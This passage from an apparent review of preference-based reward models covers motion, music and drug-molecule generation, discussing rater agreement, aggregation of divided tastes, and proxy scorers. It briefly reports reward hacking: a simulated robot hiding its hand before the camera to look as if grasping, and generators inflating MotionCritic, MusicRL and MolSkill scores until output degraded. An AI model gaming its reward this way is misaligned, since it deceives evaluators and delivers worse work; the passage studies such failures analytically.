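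The kind of comparison may be a better explanation. The original ratings covered good and bad generators and hundreds of descriptions, so a scorer could do well by telling a strong generator from a weak one. MotionPercept compares four attempts by one generator at one action. This removes those easy differences and makes the match between motion and description, which MoBERT first learned to detect, much less informative. Converting the clips to MoBERT's format may also have done some damage, and the published results don't separate these causes.

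Voas and colleagues advised checking MoBERT against relevant human judgements before using it on different data. This is good advice for any scorer reused on new data, and the check can be small, since two hundred new pairs are plenty to tell 50% accuracy from 80%.

It may apply to MotionCritic too. The FLAME test used 804 clips and a new rater, and the reported 81% suggests that what MotionCritic had learned carried over well. However, *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports only 67.7% for MotionCritic on FLAME clips. Its figures for several of the older formulas match the original ones almost exactly, so the test clips appear to be the same. Neither paper explains the gap in MotionCritic's scores. If 67.7% is right, MotionCritic is slightly worse than the ground-contact rule.

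### Text, style and emotion

MotionPercept's raters judged whether a movement looked natural, without seeing what the generator had been asked to produce. People probably agree most on this part of the task, and they might agree less if they also had to decide whether the movement matched a description.

The ratings that Voas and colleagues collected don't support this. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.70 for faithfulness and 0.65 for naturalness. Many descriptions list specific actions, such as a high kick with the right leg, and checking for these may be easier than rating naturalness on a scale.

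Both figures may be a little too high. The researchers rejected workers who strayed too far from the expected answers on test questions, and they had left the most subjective motions out of those questions. The two ratings also correlated at about 0.62 for individual motions. This may be because generators that fail at one thing tend to fail at the other, or because workers let one impression influence both answers.

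We can infer little about style or emotion from these numbers. Viewers could all agree that a walk is smooth and still disagree about whether it is sad. An animator working on a comedy may want an exaggerated, off-balance walk that raters following MotionPercept's guidance would reject. That would be a divided preference, and a single naturalness score would serve the animator badly.

Measuring how often two people would make the same choice requires several labels per preference pair, with separate questions about naturalness, match to the text, and style. A larger number of pairs, such as the 3,528 that InstructMotion supplies for text-to-motion generation, does not by itself measure this agreement.

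### Training a generator with the critic

A scorer that can distinguish good clips can also help train a generator to produce more of them. The researchers took a version of MDM already trained for 350,000 steps and trained it for 800 more, adding a loss term to raise MotionCritic's scores for its output. They kept the original training objective and included a KL penalty.

| Extra steps | MotionCritic score | Action accuracy | FID |
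|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Action accuracy is how often a classifier recognises the requested action in the generated motion. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the average and spread of a batch of generated motions with those of recorded motions, and a lower value means the two sets are closer.

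For the first 600 steps, the score rose while accuracy and FID barely worsened. It peaked at step 700, when accuracy dropped and FID tripled. Yet five new raters who compared clips from five stages of training found that quality kept improving. The stages were apparently 200 steps apart, so the raters may not have seen clips from step 700, but accuracy was even lower at step 800.

These results are compatible because the raters didn't know which action the generator had been asked to produce. They could rate a smooth walk highly even if the request was "jump". The training improved what they were judging but made the generator worse at producing the requested action, which they hadn't been asked to judge.

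The rise in FID is a less clear sign of a problem than the fall in action accuracy. In a separate comparison of 120 pairs, people preferred MDM's motion to a recorded one 62.5% of the time and the recording only 15.8% of the time, with the rest too close to call. The recordings in that dataset have quality problems, so motion that differs more from them isn't necessarily worse.

The researchers also had to cap how much a high score could count, because otherwise the generator inflated the scores of a few motions, which raised the average while overall performance got worse. They advise using MotionCritic either to train a generator or to evaluate one, but not both at once.

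One response is to reward motions for matching the text description as well. *MotionRL* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) combines MotionCritic's score with one reward for matching the description and another for closeness to a recorded motion. It leaves a motion out of training if another in the same batch is at least as good on all three rewards and better on at least one. This avoids having to choose a weight for each reward in advance. But the motion with the highest naturalness score in its batch always passes this filter, even if it doesn't match the description. Other projects, such as MoDiPO and AToM, replace the human labels with AI feedback.

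### Movements that look right and can't happen

The videos that raters judge can mislead them. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The team fixed this by adding thick lines to the picture to help raters judge depth.

Zhao and colleagues looked for a similar gap in MotionPercept. They had a simulated body, subject to gravity and contact with the floor, imitate every clip as closely as it could. The label for a clip is the distance between the original motion $x$ and the imitation $x'$:

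$$e = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2$$

The error measures how much correction a clip needed to become physically possible. Unlike a preference label, it can therefore distinguish between three clips that all lost to the same winner.

MotionCritic's scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with these labels on MDM clips. In some pairs, the clip people preferred floated above the floor or slid across it, while the one they rejected was easier to carry out. People had judged the clips' appearance correctly, but appearance was a poor indicator of whether a motion was physically feasible.

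Zhao and colleagues then trained a new scorer, PP-Motion, on both kinds of label. Its scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the physical labels and matched human choices 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.1% for MotionCritic. They take this as a sign that physical labels can improve agreement with human choices. But the difference is about six pairs out of 5,823, and MotionCritic's own accuracy varied by around half a percentage point between training runs. The safer conclusion is that PP-Motion fits the physical labels much better than MotionCritic does and predicts human preferences about as well.

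The physical labels are also a proxy, because they record what one trained controller managed to imitate. A difficult move that a gymnast could perform may get a large error because the controller failed. Zhao and colleagues argue that obeying physical laws is even more important than looking right. That is reasonable for a robot that has to carry out the movement, but in an animated film the movement only has to look right to the audience.

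Another approach is to score each quality separately. In *The Quest for Generalizable Motion Generation*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this with MBench, a benchmark with 450 prompts and nine dimensions, including jitter, foot sliding, pose quality and match to the text. To check the automatic scores, they had annotators judge the outputs of five generators on each dimension, then compared the generators' win rates from these judgements with those from the automatic scores.

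The reported correlations between MBench's rankings and human rankings are strong on most dimensions. With five generators, a random ranking has only a 1 in 120 chance of matching the human one exactly, so this is useful evidence that MBench can rank generators. It is much weaker evidence that MBench can judge individual clips, which a training signal needs to do. MoBERT, for example, correlates almost perfectly with human judgements across five sources but much less well on individual clips.

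The human labels also drew on ratings. When a pairwise choice contradicted clear ratings of the same two clips, Lin and colleagues used the ratings. Christiano and colleagues had found comparisons more consistent than ratings, so this correction should be tested separately.

The formula matched people's choices less closely for foot floating. It measures the gap between foot and ground precisely, but people barely notice when a foot hovers slightly, so their choices were close to an even split. This low agreement is not a fault in the formula if the motion is meant for a robot, but it is a problem if the motion is meant for viewers, who hardly care about the gap.

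Separate scores also show trade-offs that a single score hides. Lin and colleagues' own generator, ViMoGen, ranked first of nine for following the text but last for keeping body parts from passing through each other. MBench scores can't determine how much of this overlap is acceptable in exchange for a better match to the text, and viewers who agree perfectly about each fault may still disagree about that.

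## Music: disagreement that is not error

People often differ in their musical preferences. One person might take "upbeat workout music" to mean a retro guitar solo and another a techno beat, so low agreement between listeners doesn't necessarily mean the labelling was done badly.

### A model trained on its users' choices

Cideron and colleagues at Google DeepMind built MusicRL, the first text-to-music system tuned on human feedback. They tuned an existing model, MusicLM, on the 300,000 preference pairs from its public demo. They had given users no instructions because they wanted each person's overall taste rather than their opinion of particular features. Herremans and Roy later wrote that users judged quality, coherence and match to the text, but Cideron and colleagues mention no such criteria.

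The team trained a reward model on 285,000 of the pairs and tested it on the other 15,000. In 60% of the test pairs, it gave the higher score to the clip the user had chosen. This network began as a copy of MusicLM, and a version trained from scratch did no better than guessing.

Members of the team then listened to 156 of the pairs, and they also agreed with the users 60% of the time. The team compares this with 73–77% agreement in a well-known dataset of text summaries. With so few pairs, the true figure could be between about 52% and 68%, which is still lower than for summaries. The comparison is a little unfair to music, though, because the users had chosen the captions and knew what they hoped to hear, while the team had to guess.

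Cideron and colleagues didn't ask anyone the same question twice, so their 60% could reflect slips, taste or both. Other listening studies suggest that taste is a large part of it. In *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation* (2021), people judged how similar songs were, rather than how much they liked them, and repeated the test two weeks later. They agreed with their own earlier answers more than with other people's, although their mood affected how consistent they were.

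In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* (Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri, 2024), 62 participants rated how much they liked 22 trained singers performing the same material as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and speaking the words in two ways. Preferences were highly individual in all five styles. Listeners agreed least about pop, although the researchers had expected them to agree least about opera and most about lullabies.

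An earlier experiment that they reanalysed is even more relevant because it checked listeners' consistency. Among 146 listeners whose repeated ratings of pop singing correlated at 0.5 or higher, each person's ratings correlated on average at 0.46 with the mean of everyone else's, compared with 0.85 for pictures of faces, 0.60 for landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. The group's average therefore explains only about a fifth of the variation in one listener's ratings. Yet the average ratings from German and American participants correlated highly, so an average can be reproducible even when it describes hardly any of the individuals well.

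### What were the users listening for?

Besides the user-preference model, Cideron and colleagues used two other proxy scorers. One measured how well the music matched its text description, using a network that places both in the same mathematical space and computes how close they are. The other predicted a sound-quality rating from 1 to 5. Its training ratings came from people told to ignore the music and listen for flaws in the audio.

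Neither text match nor sound quality was much help in predicting users' choices. Users chose the clip with the better text match 51.6% of the time and the one with the better sound quality 53.3% of the time. With 15,000 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce even these small departures from 50%. Training the user-preference model without the caption made little difference to its accuracy, but training it on only three to five seconds of audio lowered its accuracy from 60% to 56%.

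The team concludes that users were responding largely to musicality, by which they mean general pleasantness. The results support a narrower conclusion, because both clips in a pair came from the same model and the same caption and so probably differed little in text match or sound quality. A user who cares a lot about the caption can't show it if both clips fit equally well. The scorers are also imperfect, and an inaccurate measure of text match will predict choices badly even if text match matters to users.

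The result for shorter clips is also ambiguous. The team reasons that a few seconds are enough to judge sound quality, so the lost accuracy must come from something that takes longer to hear. But a longer clip also gives the model more chances to detect a glitch. And with only a few seconds of audio, accuracy was still six percentage points above guessing, compared with ten for the full model.

"Musicality" here means whatever the two other scorers fail to explain, including personal taste, mood and choices made for no particular reason, so it is not a direct measurement of musicality.

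### Training on three rewards

The team then trained MusicLM with reinforcement learning on different combinations of the scorers. Raters compared the resulting models with the original, and the win rates below exclude ties.

| Model | Trained on | Win rate against MusicLM |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R | Text match and sound quality | 83% |
| MusicRL-U | User preference | 74% |
| MusicRL-RU | Text match and sound quality, then user preference | 87% |

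MusicRL-RU also beat MusicRL-R 66% of the time and MusicRL-U 62% of the time. So the users' choices contained useful information that the other two scorers did not capture, even though the reward model trained on those choices was right only 60% of the time. One likely reason is that training can amplify a weak preference that many users share, while idiosyncratic choices partly cancel out.

Training on all three rewards at once worked less well than training on them in sequence. The team suspects this is because the model over-optimises some rewards sooner than others. Text match and sound quality took around 10,000 training steps to optimise, but the model began to over-optimise the user-preference reward in under 2,000. The team therefore trained MusicRL-RU for 10,000 steps on the first two rewards and only 1,000 on user preference.

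Cideron and colleagues detected over-optimisation by tracking the scores they weren't training on. When they pushed the user-preference score too far, text match collapsed. After 10,000 steps of training on sound quality alone, the user-preference score started to fall.

The scores may also overstate the improvement. Training on user preference raised the average score from −1.5 to over 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 3 corresponds to winning about 95% of comparisons, but MusicRL-U won 74%. This is only a rough check, since the highest scores may come from later in training than the version the raters heard.

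The raters were also different people from the users. The team selected them for fluent English and more than six years' experience of listening to varied styles. In each comparison, three raters judged each of 101 pairs of clips, and their instructions mentioned text match, sound quality and overall appeal. MusicRL-R had been trained on the first two, which may have helped it. The team acknowledges that it did not ask the users whether they liked the new models better. It also chose which version of each model to test partly by listening to the output, although the team's own judgments had matched the users' choices only 60% of the time.

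### Ranking systems by vote

Listeners agree much more when the clips come from very different systems. For *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 ten-second instrumental clips with 12 systems from around mid-2024. More than 2,500 people made 15,600 comparisons. In half of these they chose the clip they preferred, and in the other half they chose the clip that better fitted a set of tags such as genre and mood.

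The fitted preference scores ran from 1.18 for the best system, Suno v3.5, to −1.37 for the worst. These scores imply that listeners would choose Suno v3.5 over the worst system about 93% of the time, and over the previous version of Suno 56% of the time. The top three systems, all commercial, beat a reference set of human recordings.

Several automatic metrics tracked these rankings. To measure preference, the researchers tested versions of the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which compares a batch of generated music with a batch of recordings, much as FID does for motion. The best version used features from a music-trained variant of CLAP, a network that matches audio to text. Such variants also came closest to people's judgements of how well clips fitted their tags. But most versions of FAD rated one system, Riffusion, well below where listeners put it. And because FAD gives one number to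 a whole batch, it can compare systems but can't show which of two songs somebody would like.

The study also provides little evidence about individual taste, because each participant answered three questions about preference and the totals imply that only one person judged each pair. All participants were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used streaming services.

Collecting votes from live users avoids some of these limits. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a site where visitors type a request and hear songs from two anonymous systems. After listening to each song for at least four seconds, they can vote for either one, call a tie or mark both as bad. The site records how long they listened and invites comments. It also gives each visitor a scrambled identifier, so researchers can link one person's votes without knowing who they are. The team planned to release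 the data monthly and expected the voters to be disproportionately American and keen on AI.

In an example the team published, someone asked for a Celtic punk song. They heard all of a 30-second song and about 49 seconds of one lasting over three minutes, then voted for the longer one. The vote records only "A", but they commented that the longer song sounded much better though it wasn't quite the style they had asked for, that they liked the shorter song's lyrics, and that it was a close call.

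Listening data can also reveal problems with the votes. According to slides by Chiang, Saito and colleagues (2025) on *Music Arena*, the median listening time for the first track was three times that for the second. Some people may be deciding before giving the second track a fair hearing.

Music Arena's collection of votes is still small. *APEX* (2026), a project to predict which AI-generated songs become popular, found 1,259 usable votes for one song over the other in four months of data. Developers have nevertheless used Music Arena votes to train general scorers, as in *TuneJury* (2026), and to test them, as in *CMI-RewardBench* (2026).

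### What one score means when tastes divide

Suppose 60% of listeners slightly prefer song A and 40% strongly prefer song B. On a scale from 0 to 10, their liking might look like this:

| | Song A | Song B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of listeners | 6 | 5 | A |
| 40% of listeners | 1 | 9 | B |
| Average liking | 4.0 | 6.6 | |

If everyone votes for their favourite, A wins by 60 to 40 and gets the higher Bradley–Terry score, by about 0.4. Yet people like B much more on average. If instead the majority loves A (9 against 1) and the minority barely prefers B (6 against 5), the averages become 7.4 for A and 3.0 for B, but the votes are the same. No training method can distinguish these two populations using only votes, however many it has.

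Votes can carry some information about the strength of preferences if people are inconsistent. Suppose each listener follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with one point of liking worth one point of score. In the first population, the majority then choose A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always choose B. A's share of the vote falls to 44%, so B wins. But this depends on people choosing the option they like less more often when their preference is weak, and votes can't distinguish a listener who consistently follows a mild preference from one with a strong preference.

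With more than two songs, the result also depends on what else is in the comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that training a Bradley–Terry model on a mixed population ranks outputs by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An output's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other outputs:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

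If the example also includes a song C, a muddier mix of B that everyone likes a little less than B, the majority rank the songs A, B, C and the minority rank them B, C, A. Song A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. Song B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so it averages 70%. B now has the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B and most people still prefer A. A generator that produces many slightly worse copies of one style could boost that style's scores in the same way.

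The theorem assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up. The learned ranking still matches average liking if disagreement is spread in the same way around every song's average. It goes wrong when some songs divide people more than others, as is likely with music.

Losing information about how strongly people hold their preferences can greatly reduce average satisfaction in the worst case. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average satisfaction a method achieves with the best possible. If people with the strongest possible preference choose their favourite 99.3% of the time, any method that uses one vote per person will, for some population, achieve at most about 39% of the possible satisfaction. RLHF and DPO can do far worse when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

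An alternative called Nash learning trains a model to win comparisons against any rival model, without giving each output a score. Its worst-case guarantee is close to the best possible, but it doesn't ensure the best result in every case. Of the three songs above, A wins a majority against each of the others, so Nash learning would play only A, even to the 40% who can't stand it.

### One score for everyone

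Most developers still use a single score. In the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), 50 music professionals compared systems, with three judging each pair, and the researchers pooled their votes. *MR-FlowDPO* (2025) notes that people judge music very differently, but its method trains on the same three automatic scores for everybody.

There is a reasonable case for pooling listeners' votes. Almost nobody wants hiss or vocals that break down into noise, and each listener's vote helps remove these faults for everyone. New users benefit without rating anything first. The large gaps between the best and worst systems suggest that shared standards still account for much of what listeners prefer.

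The case weakens as the obvious faults disappear. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (2026) points out that one group may value a feature that another despises. No setting of that feature then suits both groups. Kim and colleagues worry that votes may reflect quality more than diversity, which could make different systems' music more alike.

A developer who wants to maximise average liking could ask for ratings as well as votes, but two listeners who like a song equally may rate it 9 and 7. Giving more weight to strong feelings isn't obviously right either. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it would help a minority with a lot at stake, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

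### A score for each listener

The obvious way to handle differences in taste is to learn what each person likes. In 2025, Herremans and Roy described this approach as largely unexplored for generated music. The work since then is promising, but there is little of it.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *PAG-Agent*. They collected ten favourite songs and some personal details from each of 100 people. One AI model used this material to summarise each person's taste, and another turned the summary into instructions for an existing music generator. Later, 50 of the participants rated albums from 1 to 5 without being told that any were made for them.

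| Instructions based on | Musicality | Personal preference |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 4.30 | 3.68 |
| Personal information, used directly | 4.42 | 4.12 |
| A summary of the person's taste | 4.40 | 4.76 |

Preference ratings rose by more than a point while musicality ratings barely changed, so people could distinguish music's quality from how well it suited them. Some of the gain may come from getting the genre right. The researchers also built an automatic score for how well an album fits a person. It correlated with preference at 0.64 and only weakly with musicality (−0.16), which makes it a candidate for a personalised reward. They used it only to evaluate music, not to train a generator.

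Favourite songs and personal details are a lot to ask for, but votes alone may not be enough to replace them. In *Inferring Value Criteria from Ordinal Preferences* (Hidaka, Imasato and colleagues, 2026), a language model composed short pieces, saw how a rater ranked them, and tried to infer the rater's criteria. The raters were 16 simple programs, such as one that favoured a tempo of 150 beats per minute. After 20 rounds, the model had closed 52% of the gap between the starting piece and a perfect score. Generating 60 varied pieces with no feedback and keeping the best closed 62%. Feedback helped for only two of the 16 raters, and the model's predictions about unfamiliar music were close to chance. Real listeners would presumably be harder to learn from, because their tastes are more complicated and they apply them less consistently.

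Results are better for text. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 65.2% accuracy in predicting individual users' choices, compared with 60.6% for a larger Bradley–Terry model. In *MusicTwins* (2026), Liessens Dujardin and Miao trained a model to respond to music recordings as a particular person would, based on that person's online writing. They mention that it could be used as a reward model but haven't tested this.

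The main obstacle is that each person casts few votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that a platform can collect many comparisons and still struggle to get several from any one user. A separate voting site, Artificial Analysis' *Music Arena Leaderboard*, shows visitors their own ranking of systems after 30 votes. Even twelve systems make 66 pairs, so a ranking based on 30 votes must be very uncertain.

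Scores for groups need fewer votes from each person, but only work if the groups follow taste. Age and country are easy to record and may say little about whether someone likes loud drums. Even a good personal score will sometimes be wrong, because the same person wants different music for running and for falling asleep. A sensible compromise would start from the shared score and add a personal adjustment that grows as votes come in:

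$$r_i(y) = r_{\text{shared}}(y) + d_i(y)$$

Here $d_i$ is how much more or less person $i$ likes a song than listeners do on average. It starts at zero, so a new user gets the shared score. The developer has to store a record of each person's taste, which some users may not want.

### A spread of scores

If a developer has votes but doesn't know who cast them, a reward model can still estimate how much people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each output a range of scores. In the simplest version, song A has an average score $\mu_A$ and a spread $\sigma_A$, and

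$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

Two songs might both average 0, one inoffensive (spread 0.2) and the other divisive (spread 3). Against a weak song that averages −1 with a spread of 0.2, the inoffensive song wins almost every time and the divisive one wins 63% of the time. Against a strong song that averages 1 with the same spread of 0.2, the inoffensive song almost always loses, while the divisive one still wins 37% of the time. The model can learn the spread from results like these, even though an ordinary score might rate the two songs equally.

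The researchers tested the idea on chatbot answers. Some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, and the model wasn't told which instruction applied to which label. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, but 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture indicated that a factor missing from the model's data was affecting the labels.

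A wide spread of votes on a song does not identify its cause. The spread can be the same whether half the audience loves the song or everyone judges it carelessly. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated votes from the same people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest penalising outputs with a wide spread, which made their reward model less likely to favour harmful answers. In music, the same penalty would favour songs that nobody minds over songs that some people love. It would be better to offer the listener two contrasting songs whenever the spread is wide. Their choice would also label their taste.

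## Molecules: expert intuition and slow outcomes

A chemist's preference for one compound over another can be wrong in a way that liking a song can't, because the compound may turn out to be toxic or fail to dissolve. Someone has to make and test the compound to find out, and a project can afford to do that for only a small share of the candidates. Chemists judge the rest largely by looking at drawings of their structures.

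### How far chemists agree

In 2002 the drug company Pharmacia had 13 medicinal chemists review about 22,000 compounds it might acquire and reject any they found undesirable. The compounds came in 11 lists of roughly 2,000. The company had secretly added to every list the same 250 compounds, which a very experienced senior chemist had already rejected (Lajiness, Maggiora and Shanmugasundaram, 2004, *Assessment of the Consistency of Medicinal Chemists in Reviewing Sets of Compounds*).

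The reviewers were not very consistent. *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules* (Ertl and Schuffenhauer, 2009) reports that a second chemist rejected only 24% of the compounds that the first had rejected. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes about the industry, puts this overlap at 23% for the lists in general and 28% for the planted compounds. Most reviewers took two lists, so they saw the planted compounds twice. Lowe says they repeated only half of their rejections the second time.

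An overlap of 24% is hard to interpret without knowing how much each chemist rejected. Two chemists who each rejected a random quarter of a list would overlap by 25%, so the figure could be close to chance or well above it. The gap between 28% and 50% is more informative because both figures concern the same compounds. Chemists agreed with themselves more than with their colleagues, which suggests that each had a personal standard but applied it inconsistently.

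Chemists seem to agree more about ease of synthesis, which is a narrower question. Ertl and Schuffenhauer asked nine chemists at Novartis to score 40 molecules for it from 1 to 10. The squared correlation between two chemists' scores averaged 0.72, or a correlation of about 0.85. The chemists agreed most on very simple and very complex molecules, but for a few molecules, some of their scores differed by six points or more.

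Ertl and Schuffenhauer also cite an older study by Takaoka and colleagues, in which five chemists rated 3,980 molecules as easy, possible or hard to make. They report correlations of 0.40 to 0.56 between the chemists' ratings. However, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, say that range is for ratings of drug-likeness, or how much a molecule resembles a usable drug. If they are right, the chemists were answering a vaguer question than how easy a molecule is to make, so lower agreement would be expected.

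Agreement can be high when the question is narrower still. In *The use of 2D fingerprint methods*, 143 experts judged whether the molecules in each of 100 pairs were similar. At least nine in ten gave the same answer on 59 of the pairs. So chemists probably disagree about which compounds to pursue because they reach different conclusions from the drawings, not because they read them differently.

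### The criteria chemists report and the ones they use

Kutchukian and colleagues studied how chemists choose which molecules to pursue. They sent 19 chemists at three Novartis sites about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that chemists build up into drugs. The fragments came in eight batches over two months, with no biological data. The chemists had to pick the ones they would follow up if a screening experiment identified them, and the researchers deliberately kept the instructions vague.

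For each chemist, the researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether that chemist would accept a fragment. They sorted 72 measurable features into 14 types of information, such as size, polarity and the arrangement of rings, and looked for the smallest set that predicted the choices well. They used two kinds of classifier so that the result wouldn't depend on the choice of classifier.

The usual measure of accuracy here is the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen accepted fragment above a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A benchmark classifier scored above 0.7 for 15 of the 19 chemists, so most of them were choosing by some consistent rule.

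The rules looked simple, since the main classifiers needed only 2.1 types of information on average and the second kind needed 1.6. In a questionnaire afterwards, the chemists reported using an average of 8.1. Every chemist named at least one property that neither classifier needed, and overall the reported criteria were not systematically related to the ones the classifiers used. One chemist listed several properties but left out size, which was the most important property in both classifiers. Another, who had written a list of mostly ring-related features before starting and kept it at hand throughout, reported their criteria more accurately.

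The people choosing rental homes in the studies by Morris and colleagues reported their own criteria much more accurately, but they worked from a list of attributes rather than a drawing.

There are two reasons to be careful when comparing 8.1 with 2.1. First, a chemist may have a criterion that rarely comes into play, such as refusing a particular reactive group, and a classifier can predict nearly every choice without it. Second, the researchers had removed fragments with undesirable groups, poor solubility or extreme properties before the study began, so a chemist who cares about solubility had little chance to show it. Still, the method would probably have detected eight criteria if each had mattered a good deal, since it could recover at least four in tests on simulated chemists with known rules.

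The chemists mostly looked at the same properties of the fragments but preferred different values for them. Ring arrangement mattered most to eight of them, but one liked single rings and unfused pairs while another preferred three rings fused together. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, rejecting 7% and accepting 1%.

Kutchukian and colleagues conclude that the chemists' limited agreement was about bad fragments. That may be an artefact of the acceptance rate. The chemists accepted 45% of fragments on average, and 19 people accepting at random at that rate would agree on about ten rejections for every acceptance. They would agree on about 3% of fragments in total, so the chemists' 8% is above chance, though not by much.

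Some of the disagreement also came from how strict the chemists were. One accepted 7% of the fragments and another 97%. Those who said they picked only the best accepted 13% on average, and those who said they excluded only the worst accepted 61%. Two chemists accepting 13% and 61% would disagree about nearly half the fragments even if they ranked them identically.

### What MolSkill learned from 5,000 comparisons

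A pairwise question avoids the problem of where to set a threshold, because the chemist has to choose one compound however strict they are. To collect the gut reactions of 35 Novartis chemists, Choung and colleagues asked them to imagine an early computer screen for an oral drug and say which of two compounds they would follow up. The reward model trained on their answers is called MolSkill.

Two trial rounds measured agreement, with nine chemists in the first and 14 in the second. All of them judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeats with the order shuffled. Agreement between chemists, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Chemists' agreement with their own earlier choices was 0.60 and 0.59. If both answers are equally common, two chemists chose the same compound 66% to 70% of the time, and a chemist repeated a choice about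 80% of the time. The raw repeat rates listed for individual chemists are somewhat higher, from 79% to 100%.

Choung and colleagues say this agreement is better than in earlier studies, and they credit the pairwise format. The choice of pairs may also have helped. They drew compounds from a public database, removed those with known problems, grouped the remaining 1.8 million into 1,000 clusters by structure, and paired compounds from different clusters. Choosing between two very different molecules should be easier than choosing between two similar ones, as chemists have to do later in a project.

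The main run collected more than 5,000 answers in batches of 1,000. After each batch, the researchers favoured new pairs that the model was least certain about, a form of active learning. They never showed a pair to two chemists, because agreement in the trial rounds seemed good enough to treat all 35 as a single judge. This covered more molecules for the same effort, but the researchers could not tell whether MolSkill's labels came from chemists with opposite tastes.

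In cross-validation, where the model predicts labels held back from training, the AUROC rose steadily from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to more than 0.74 with 5,000, and it was still rising. On the pairs from the trial rounds, it levelled off at about 0.75. The researchers suggest that those sets were too small to show further gains. There may also have been little left to gain, because if two chemists agree only 66% to 70% of the time, even a perfect scorer would reach an AUROC of about 0.8 to 0.85 on their labels.

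The researchers then compared MolSkill's scores with standard computed properties. No correlation exceeded 0.4 in absolute value, and the strongest was with QED, a common formula for how drug-like a compound looks. Molecules that are easier to make also scored slightly better. The researchers take the low correlations as a sign that MolSkill captures something existing formulas miss. However, they had already removed compounds with very high or very low QED, which would weaken any correlation with it and may partly explain the result.

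Finally, the researchers used MolSkill to steer a molecule generator. It produced sensible mixtures of rings and short carbon chains when optimised for good scores, and long floppy chains and reactive groups such as azides when optimised for bad ones. The researchers had to stop the optimisation once scores reached the edge of the range seen in training, because beyond it the generator exploited the model and produced odd or invalid molecules. Novartis now routinely uses MolSkill to filter lists of compounds that are too long for anyone to read.

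### Knowledge or shared habit

Choung and colleagues tested MolSkill against chemists' choices and other formulas, but not against laboratory measurements of the compounds in the pairs. These results therefore don't show that the compounds MolSkill prefers make better drugs.

In the test that came closest to measuring an outcome, MolSkill had to tell approved drugs from molecules that a computer had built by combining atoms in every allowed way. It could do this, while QED struggled. But the drugs were also much larger than the computer-built molecules. With the larger drugs left out, QED could also separate the two sets, and on the smallest drugs both scores were close to guessing. A deeper problem is that chemists learn their trade partly from approved drugs, so they would prefer similar molecules whether or not the similarity predicts anything.

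Some of chemists' preferences seem to reflect habit. The fragments that MolSkill scores worst include phenols and free acids, yet paracetamol is a phenol and aspirin is an acid. Kutchukian and colleagues cite an argument that neither drug would count as a suitable candidate today. Lowe (2015) admits that chemists, himself included, often reject structures because they are unfamiliar, and that this surely throws away useful compounds. His example is the diabetes drug metformin, a small, nitrogen-rich molecule from a class that few chemists have explored.

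These examples don't prove much, since any rule of thumb has famous exceptions. Avoiding phenols might still be right nine times out of ten. Settling the matter would require data on compounds that chemists disliked but somebody made anyway. If the compounds chemists preferred were more soluble or less toxic than these, that would be evidence that their preferences reflect knowledge. The evidence would be stronger if the preferences still predicted these results after accounting for how common each compound's fragments are in existing drugs, because familiarity alone couldn't explain that.

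An inexpensive version of this test uses old projects. *Back to the future of lead optimization* (Mas, Filoche-Rommé and colleagues, 2026) replays four industrial drug projects from dated records. A selection strategy chooses the next compounds using only what the team knew at the time, and the recorded assay values show how good the choices were. Some of the strategies are based on medicinal chemists' rules of thumb. MolSkill, or a panel of chemists who had never worked on the target, could be tested the same way.

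The outcomes in the records are also slow and partial. One project covers 1,015 molecules made between July 2001 and September 2007. Mas and colleagues have three measurements for these molecules: how tightly a compound binds to its target, how well it dissolves, and how it divides between fat and water. None of these measurements shows whether a compound would be safe in a patient.

Replays also include only compounds that a chemist once thought worth making, so they can't show how the rejected ones would have performed. They have no measurements for molecules that nobody has made, so they can't show that a newly generated molecule is bad, as *On The Difficulty of Validating Molecular Generative Models Realistically* (2023) points out. Making new molecules solves that problem, but it is expensive, and people usually choose which ones to make.

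### Can language models supply the judgement?

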